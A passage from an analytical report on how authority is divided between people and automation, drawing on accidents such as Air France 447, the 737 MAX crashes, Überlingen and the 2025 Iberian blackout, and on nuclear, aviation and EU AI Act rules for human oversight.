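The decisions that mattered were made before the blackout of 28 April 2025. A Spanish government committee concluded that June that Red Eléctrica had scheduled too few power stations to control voltage that day. One had become unavailable the evening before, and the company had not replaced it. The committee also found that some of the scheduled stations had not lowered the voltage as much as they should have, and that some generators had disconnected too early. Red Eléctrica and the power companies blamed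 each other.

People were much more useful once events slowed enough for them to respond. Staff rebuilt the grid in stages, using hydroelectric stations and electricity from France and Morocco, and had restored Spain's transmission network by about four the next morning.

### Why stepping in failed

| Event | Person's role | Time available | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Monitoring | 2 to 4 seconds if attentive | Not watching; alarm 0.2 seconds before impact |
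| Air France 447 | Taking over | 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning | Confusing displays; no relevant practice |
| Lion Air 610 | Counteracting automation | About 10 minutes | Unknown function; false warnings |
| Ethiopian 302 | Counteracting automation | About 4 minutes | Wheel too stiff to turn |
| Tornado | Rejecting a classification | About 1 minute | No independent evidence |
| Iberian blackout | Manual control | 84 seconds from the first rise in voltage | Collapse faster than manual switching |

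Lack of time only partly explains these accidents. The Lion Air pilots had more time than anyone else in the table, but they spent it correcting the effect of a fault they couldn't identify. Another ten minutes would have helped only if they had used it to find the switches. In Spain, by contrast, the last eight seconds were too short for even perfect information to make a difference.

More alarms would have helped in Tempe if they had come sooner, but they probably would not have helped in the other accidents. Pilots on the two Boeings and the Airbus already had too many alarms, and the false ones made the real ones harder to believe. Simulator studies of automation failures usually present one staged fault at a time, so they may understate how hard it is to pick out the important warning.

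Practice helps only if it covers the right task. The Patriot crew had practised firing quickly but needed to recognise a false target. The Air France pilots had practised stalls they knew were coming. The Lion Air pilots could not have practised for MCAS, because they had no way of knowing it existed.

Vasquez's case is the clearest example of over-reliance on automation, since she could have seen Herzberg if she had been watching the road. The Patriot crew also relied on the machine too much, but the army had trained them to do so. The Air France pilots may have followed the flight director when they should have ignored it, but their worst error was failing to act on a correct stall warning, which is the opposite of over-reliance. The Lion Air and Ethiopian pilots tried to counteract the automation until they crashed.

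No operator could reliably have stopped the final cascade in Spain or responded to an alarm 0.2 seconds before a collision. Designs that depend on such responses fail Feigh and Pritchett's first requirement, that whoever receives a function must be able to perform it. Designs that depend on someone watching a nearly faultless car for hours also fail it, though less obviously. Vasquez could have seen Herzberg on that drive, but the NTSB also concluded that people are very poor at monitoring automation for rare failures. A company with hundreds of drivers should expect some to be looking away when the software fails, even if each is capable of watching the road.

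### Qantas Flight 72

Eight months before the Air France accident, another A330 crew landed safely after an emergency that began in a similar way. On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72 was cruising towards Perth with 315 people on board when one of its three air-data units began sending false readings. The autopilot disconnected and the captain took over. Stall and overspeed warnings sounded repeatedly, although the aircraft was neither stalling nor flying too fast.

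About two minutes later, the flight computers accepted a false reading and pushed the nose down. The aircraft lost 650 feet, throwing unbelted passengers and crew against the ceiling. The captain pulled back on his control stick, got no response at first, and then levelled the aircraft. It dived again less than three minutes later, and he levelled it again. The crew could not clear the fault or trust the automation, so they declared an emergency, flew by hand to the airfield at Learmonth and landed about 50 minutes after the first dive.

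At least 119 people were hurt, 12 of them seriously, but everyone survived. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (2011) judged the crew's response timely and appropriate. It knew of no other dive caused by this computer flaw in more than 28 million flight hours on A330s and the related A340s. Engineers are unlikely to write a procedure for something that rare, so having pilots who could improvise was valuable.

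The Qantas pilots were right to disregard a stall warning, and the Air France pilots were wrong to, so neither always obeying alarms nor ignoring them when the instruments disagree would have been a safe rule for both flights. The Qantas pilots had daylight, clear weather and a visible horizon to compare with their instruments, while the Air France pilots were in cloud at night. The Qantas aircraft was also easier to recover than the Lion Air aircraft, because each false command lasted less than two seconds and the controls then worked normally.

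The Qantas and earlier Lion Air crews both succeeded by switching off the faulty automation or flying without it, though neither fully understood the fault at the time. Designers can make that easier by providing a simple way to disconnect a function that leaves people with controls they can physically operate. The Ethiopian pilots had a simple way to disconnect the function, but it did not leave them with controls they could physically operate.

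### Where the blame fell

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that blame for failures of automated systems tends to fall on the nearest person, even if that person had little control. She says the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Air France 447 is one of her main examples.

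Testing the claim requires knowing who took the blame and how much control they had. In Tempe, prosecutors charged the operator, Vasquez, with negligent homicide and declined to charge Uber. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023), she pleaded guilty to endangerment and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor said she had only one job, to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer argued that once Uber had put her in the car without a second employee, a crash was only a matter of time.

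The evidence about how much control Vasquez had is less favourable to Elish's argument. Vasquez spent two to four seconds looking down when she could probably have avoided the crash. Her lawyers said that she was looking at a work messaging program and that the television programme was playing on a different phone, but even on that account she was not watching the road. She bore some responsibility, and the court did not punish her for failing at a task beyond her ability. The case fits Elish's argument better as an example of blame that should have extended further. Uber had chosen to restrict the automatic braking, remove the second operator and leave the videos unwatched, and nobody faced charges for those decisions.

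The NTSB spread responsibility more widely than the court did. It named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. It also listed contributing factors, including Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to deal with their complacency, Arizona's lax supervision of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did. The NTSB does not assign legal fault, so its conclusions can differ from a prosecutor's without either being wrong.

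The 737 MAX crashes do not fit the claim well. Most official action was directed at the aircraft and the companies involved, although Boeing's defenders blamed the pilots, particularly after the first crash, and investigators criticised how the crews had handled the emergencies. Aviation authorities grounded the aircraft worldwide. The US regulator revoked the certificate of the shop that had miscalibrated the sensor, as the Los Angeles Times reported. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the regulator about MCAS. Molloy reports that Indonesia's investigators regarded Boeing as the catalyst for the first crash, though not its only cause.

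US prosecutors put only one person on trial, a Boeing technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. He was neither in the cockpit nor near the top of the company. This suggests a weaker version of Elish's claim, that criminal blame tends to fall on individuals whose actions are easy to describe, whatever their role.

Two cases can't establish how common either pattern is, and these two differ in ways that could easily affect who takes the blame. Vasquez survived and could stand trial, while the MAX pilots died. The second MAX crash also made it much harder to believe that one weak crew was the problem.

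### What accident reports leave out

Investigators who read the Air France recordings know how the flight ended, so they know that the stall warning was correct and the fear of flying too fast was mistaken. The pilots faced both possibilities at once. The BEA tried to allow for this by describing how the situation might have looked from each seat, but much of its account covers only what may have happened. Neither co-pilot ever mentioned the stall warning, so the BEA could not determine whether they had heard it and dismissed it or had never taken it in.

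Agencies also choose which incidents to investigate based on how they ended. The crew who landed the faulty 737 MAX in Jakarta had encountered the danger and found a remedy, but investigators studied their flight closely only because the plane crashed on its next one. Someone who reads only about crashes will conclude that people make poor backups for automation, while reading only about flights like Qantas 72 will lead to the opposite conclusion. Neither set of cases can be used to estimate the share of failures that people catch.

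Judging how well operators prevent crashes requires counting the crashes they prevented as well as the ones they failed to prevent. The NTSB recorded 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in automated mode between September 2016 and March 2018, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. It did not report how often operators had prevented a crash. Uber may have had much of the data, because operators who took control could press a button marked "Critical" on a tablet to flag potentially dangerous situations. Some of those takeovers would have been unnecessary, but engineers could have replayed each one in simulation to see what the car would have done by itself, then compared the number of crashes that operators prevented with the number they did not.

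## Safety systems, standards and laws that settle who has the final say

Uber's test driver had 0.2 seconds between the alarm and the collision, and Spain's grid operators had only a few seconds to stop the final cascade. When engineers can foresee an emergency that fast, they can assign the response to a machine and decide in advance whether anyone may stop it. For slower emergencies, regulators decide how soon a design may rely on a person to act. A European Union law also requires that people be able to oversee certain AI systems.

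### Automatic reactor shutdown

Some reactor faults develop faster than an operator can work out what has gone wrong, so a protection system shuts the reactor down automatically. In the US Westinghouse design, sensors send signals to two separate sets of logic circuits, each of which can open its own circuit breaker. Opening either breaker cuts the power that holds the control rods above the core. The rods then drop into the core and stop the nuclear reaction. Operators can also shut the reactor down manually.

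Idaho National Laboratory's *Westinghouse Reactor Protection System* used records from 1984 to 1995 to estimate how often the system would fail to shut down the reactor. In one version of the design, the automatic system alone would fail about once in every 45,000 times it was needed. With operators as a backup, failures would fall by 75%, to about once in 180,000.

Operators help mainly because the manual signal bypasses the parts most likely to fail. Each set of logic sends its signal to the breaker through a single circuit card, and the failure of both cards together accounts for 46% of the automatic system's failure probability. A manual shutdown avoids the cards, but it can't free a stuck rod or open a jammed breaker. The published shares of failure probability imply that operators remove almost none of the risk from rods and breakers, and only about 40% of the risk from the devices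 that compare sensor readings with their limits, perhaps because a failure in those devices also leaves operators with fewer signs that a shutdown is due.

These figures come from a model built on component failures, not from observing how often operators rescued reactors, and the equipment has changed since. The model still shows why a human backup can be worth having even when the machine is far more reliable, provided the two fail for different reasons.

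### How soon a design may rely on an operator

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation gives its inspectors a rule of thumb in *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024). Safety systems should start automatically for any fault that needs a response within about 30 minutes, and the plant should stay safe for that long without human help. Operators may start a safety system early or step in if one fails, but they should not be able to switch off or weaken a working one while the conditions that triggered it persist.

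Suppose an alarm reaches the control room at minute 0. The crew needs 12 minutes to work out what is wrong and 5 to start a cooling system by hand, and cooling must begin by minute 33. A real crew would probably finish at minute 17. Under the 30-minute rule, though, the designer can't count on the crew to begin the manual start before minute 30, so the designer must assume they finish at minute 35, two minutes late. The designer has to automate the start or justify an exception for keeping it manual. If the deadline were minute 40, the manual start would be acceptable.

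The number has little evidence behind it, and ONR acknowledges that it doesn't come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need. The rule is based on the premise that people make most errors just after an event begins, when they face many alarms and don't yet understand the situation. It is meant to make designers install automatic systems that can handle the event without operators for a while. ONR accepts shorter times for simple jobs, such as when a crane driver only has to stop the crane.

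The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considered a rule on operator response times for more than 20 years. Its *Item B-17* records a 1982 analysis that assumed automatic controls would fail about once in 10,000 demands, while trained operators would fail once in 100 in the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later. The staff thought a more detailed analysis could change the balance of costs and benefits by a factor of 10 to 100. In 1995 advisers to the NRC opposed using an industry standard on response times to settle the issue, because they could not review the standard's technical basis. The NRC closed the issue in 2000 without a new requirement, reasoning that better training, simulators and emergency procedures had dealt with it.

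The current edition of that standard, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), includes methods for calculating, validating and tracking the time that manual actions need. Validation matters because plants have an incentive to underestimate that time. In *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997), the NRC warned that more plants were relying on operators instead of automatic equipment, often without considering how people would perform.

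At Salem Unit 2 in New Jersey, operators had to help switch the emergency cooling pumps to a new water source before a tank ran low. A 1996 change to the plant's procedure left them 11.3 minutes to do this after a small pipe break. The plant tested its crews only on easier cases because its simulator could not reproduce the hardest one, in which a valve failed to close automatically. Its analysis also left out mistakes that operators could plausibly make. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission found that the plant had not justified the change.

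### A fighter aircraft that takes control from its pilot

A fighter pilot who blacks out in a hard turn may be seconds from hitting the ground. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, 26% of US Air Force aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths occur when pilots fly undamaged aircraft into the ground. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map. When a collision is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity.

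The ground collision avoidance system (GCAS) intervenes only at the last moment because unnecessary interventions would annoy or disorient pilots, who might then switch it off. The FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction* puts avoiding the ground last among three top-level requirements. The system does not act unless intervening is certain to make the flight safer.

Pilots wanted final authority over their aircraft, and the test team first let them override the manoeuvre at any time. But in tests, a push in the wrong direction lasting only 0.3 seconds made the aircraft lose hundreds of feet more altitude, according to an account published by NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre. The team then locked pilots out of roll and yaw during the recovery. Pilots can still pull up harder, within limits, and can turn the system off with a switch on the control stick.

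Under this arrangement, the pilot can still override the system, but only deliberately, so a startled pilot is less likely to disrupt the recovery by accident. A pilot who turns the system off also still has an aircraft that flies normally, which the crew of Ethiopian 302 did not have after switching theirs off.

Lockheed Martin credits the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, probably from an earlier count. In one case, a student pilot lost consciousness during a high-speed manoeuvre. The system levelled the wings and began to climb, and the student regained consciousness and pulled up harder.

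Counting a "save" means judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. That judgement is very convincing when an unconscious pilot is diving at the ground, but less so when a distracted pilot might have looked up in time. DefenceTalk reports 34 such F-16 crashes, with 24 deaths, between 1992 and 2004, or about 2.6 crashes a year. At that rate, 12 saves would equal between four and five years of crashes, which is plausible for a system that entered service in 2014. The laboratory's claim that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these deaths is harder to assess because it describes the system's potential rather than its record across the fleet. None of these counts includes unnecessary pull-ups.

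Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy will also fit the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to two more types of aircraft. The system suits its job unusually well because a pilot almost never wants to hit the ground, whereas few decisions in a chemical plant are so clear.

### Two instructions over Überlingen

With Auto GCAS, only the pilot and the machine can take control, but when two airliners are about to collide, an air traffic controller may also be giving orders. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which detects nearby aircraft and tells each crew to climb or descend. If both aircraft have it, their systems coordinate so that one climbs and the other descends.

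On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev carrying 69 people, many of them schoolchildren, was at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. A Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was approaching at the same height. The controller in Zurich was working alone at two workstations, and maintenance had disabled his main telephone lines and part of his conflict-warning equipment. He noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend 43 seconds before the two aircraft collided.

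Seven seconds later, TCAS told the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed. One of the Tupolev's pilots pointed out the command to climb, but the controller repeated his instruction to descend, and the crew kept descending. The controller could not see the TCAS commands on his screen and didn't hear the Boeing's crew report their descent. The aircraft collided at about 34,900 feet, killing all 71 people aboard.

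The crews would probably have avoided the collision if both had followed the same authority, whichever it was. If the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. If the Tupolev had climbed, the aircraft would have moved apart.

Germany's accident investigators reported in 2004 that international rules, national rules and manuals about TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operating manual described the controller's instructions as the main protection and TCAS as an additional aid, so the crew were following their manual when they trusted the controller.

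The International Civil Aviation Organization changed its procedures in November 2003. Pilots must now follow a command from TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, even if a controller says the opposite, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the command. They must tell the controller as soon as they can, and the controller must then not try to change the aircraft's flight path until the crew reports that the conflict is over. Giving TCAS priority makes sense because it updates both aircraft's positions about once a second and coordinates the two crews' manoeuvres, while the controller may be working from a radar picture several seconds old.

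The rule removed the ambiguity, but it still depends on how pilots respond. *Automatic Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, from the international pilots' federation IFALPA, states that pilots should start the manoeuvre within 5 seconds, or within 2.5 if the command changes. Kuchar and Drumm of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory examined radar recordings from around Boston in 2007, after the rule had changed. Only about 13% of responses were as quick and strong as TCAS assumes, and in nearly a quarter of cases the aircraft moved in the opposite direction to the command. Some of those pilots had probably seen the other aircraft and judged it no threat.

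Airbus has since developed an autopilot mode, first certified on the A380, that flies the manoeuvre itself. IFALPA notes that this avoids opposite reactions and overreactions. Pilots can still fly the manoeuvre by hand.

### How the US nuclear regulator reviews a division of work

A priority rule can settle one conflict, but the designers of a new reactor have to divide hundreds of functions between people and automation. The NRC uses NUREG-0711, last revised in 2012, to review how they do this. Reviewers look for a documented process and leave the division itself to the designers.

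Designers first list the functions that the plant needs and trace each one to specific equipment. They then assign each function to people, automation or both, and give technical reasons. Suppose one function is to keep cooling water flowing, and the designers leave it to an operator to start the standby pump. They next do a task analysis to work out what the operator must see, decide and do, and use the results to plan staffing, displays, procedures and training. Crews then try the finished design in a simulator. If the crews can't start the pump in time, the designers have to revisit the allocation.

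Kovesdi finds several gaps in the guidance for such work. The guidance suits new plants better than old ones, where engineers must buy commercial control systems that they can configure in only a few ways. It concentrates on safety and offers little help with power production. Few worked examples are public, so engineers can't easily see what a good analysis looks like.

The guidance on allocation is also old. Its main technical basis is a literature review that the NRC published in 1983. NRC staff looked for something better in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us*, screening 8,729 sources and keeping 123. Of those, about 39% offered purely qualitative methods and nearly 25% quantitative ones. The qualitative methods did not clearly account for reactors that rely partly on gravity or natural circulation for safety. An earlier NRC evaluation had found the existing guidance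 insufficient for automation whose share of the work changes during operation, particularly on what should trigger a change.

The staff suggest using simulators and large language models to improve the methods. Their review is meant to prepare for an update to the guidance and does not change it. A separate draft rule from October 2024 would require advanced reactor applicants to show how they divide safety functions between people, automation and passive features.

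Most of the sources recommended a moderate level of automation, where the machine either waits for approval or gives the operator a limited time to intervene. Nearly all those that discussed keeping people involved recommended that people make the decisions in high-risk situations. Counting recommendations doesn't measure whether they work, and automatic reactor shutdown is an exception, because regulators require the machine to make that high-risk decision.

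It would be hard to show that NUREG-0711 itself reduces operator errors. New US reactors go through much the same review, so there is no obvious comparison group.

### Europe's levels of AI in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by how much authority people keep. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning describes six levels. The pump examples are rough equivalents.

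| Level | What the AI does | Human authority | At the pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps gather and analyse information | Full | Highlights unusual vibration |
| 1B | Supports a decision | Full | Recommends stopping the pump |
| 2A | Acts under a person's direction | Full | Runs a shutdown that the operator requests |
| 2B | Shares decisions and actions with a person | Partial | Agrees with the operator which pumps each will handle |
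| 3A | Decides and acts, with a person able to override | Limited | Stops the pump and alerts the operator |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no possible override | None | Stops the pump whatever the operator does |

Unlike Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels, this scale separates help with information from help with a decision. It is less precise about vetoes, because a design that waits a minute for an objection and one that acts immediately could both be at 3A.

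In November 2025 EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, covering Levels 1 and 2. Consultation ran until February 2026, and EASA planned a second proposal to fit the specifications into the rules for particular parts of aviation. As a consultation draft, the first proposal is not binding, and it does not cover the levels at which people lose most of their authority. The levels apply only to AI, so conventional software can take control of an aircraft without being assigned a level.

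EASA's proposal is partly a response to the EU AI Act, which does not apply its requirements for high-risk systems directly to aircraft but leaves them to aviation law.

### What Article 14 requires

The AI Act treats a system as high-risk if it falls within certain listed uses or is a safety component of certain regulated products. The listed uses include safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Software that protects a water company's pumps could therefore be high-risk. Protecting a solvent pump is not a listed use, though the same software might still qualify under the rules for products.

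Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much, a tendency the Act calls "automation bias"
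- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, point out that the Act does not prohibit fully automated operation. They distinguish a supervisor, who can interrupt a system, from a gatekeeper, whose approval it needs, and Article 14 generally requires only a supervisor. The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

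The duty to stay aware of automation bias is sensible but will probably have little effect, because warnings alone did little in experiments by Skitka, Manzey and their colleagues. Developers could comply more usefully by showing operators evidence independent of the system's recommendation.

The override and stop provisions could also conflict with good engineering if regulators applied them without the qualification about what is appropriate. ONR wants operators to be unable to stop a safety system that is working correctly. Auto GCAS blocks part of the pilot's control for a similar reason. A stop button gives no protection when stopping is dangerous, as with a pump that cools a reactor vessel.

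Most high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force a few days earlier postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). As of early October 2026, the duties were due to apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies need in order to comply were late. Nobody can yet measure what Article 14 achieves, because no company has had to follow it.

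### Whether mandatory approval protects anyone

Some people want laws to go further and require a person's approval before an automated system acts. The best argument for this is that the person may know about something the system doesn't detect, such as a technician standing beside a pump. Approval makes the most sense when an action is hard to reverse and can wait, such as deleting a live database.

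A legal requirement can also protect the approval step. If approval is voluntary, a manager under pressure to raise output can remove it, much as Uber removed its second operator. Staff who refuse a recommendation are in a stronger position if the law gives them the job of approving it, and an inspector can easily check whether that job exists.

Checking whether the person does any good is much harder. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect. He argued that the policies can make matters worse by giving governments a reason to adopt faulty algorithms. The policies he studied concern public administration, where officials may have weeks to decide, but managers of a plant might likewise accept less accurate software, or leave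 out an automatic limit, because an operator has to approve every action.

Evidence from software supports his concern. Anthropic's testers caught fewer than one in seven dangerous commands, and Amazon's rule on senior sign-off gave reviewers authority but no extra time. An approver who misses something in these conditions may also be blamed for it, as Elish warned.

Mandatory approval is therefore worth having only where the approver has enough time and independent information, and where someone has tested whether they catch errors. Nuclear regulators already ask for something similar. The Salem plant had to show that operators could act as the procedure said they would, even in the worst case. Article 14's requirement for effective oversight could support a similar test, but it doesn't set a minimum time or a share of errors that people must catch.

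A regulator could ask a plant to run a simulator test that mixes wrong recommendations in with real ones, at the pace of a busy shift. If operators approved 80 out of 100 wrong recommendations, the approval step would be catching a fifth of the errors, and the plant would need another safeguard for the rest.
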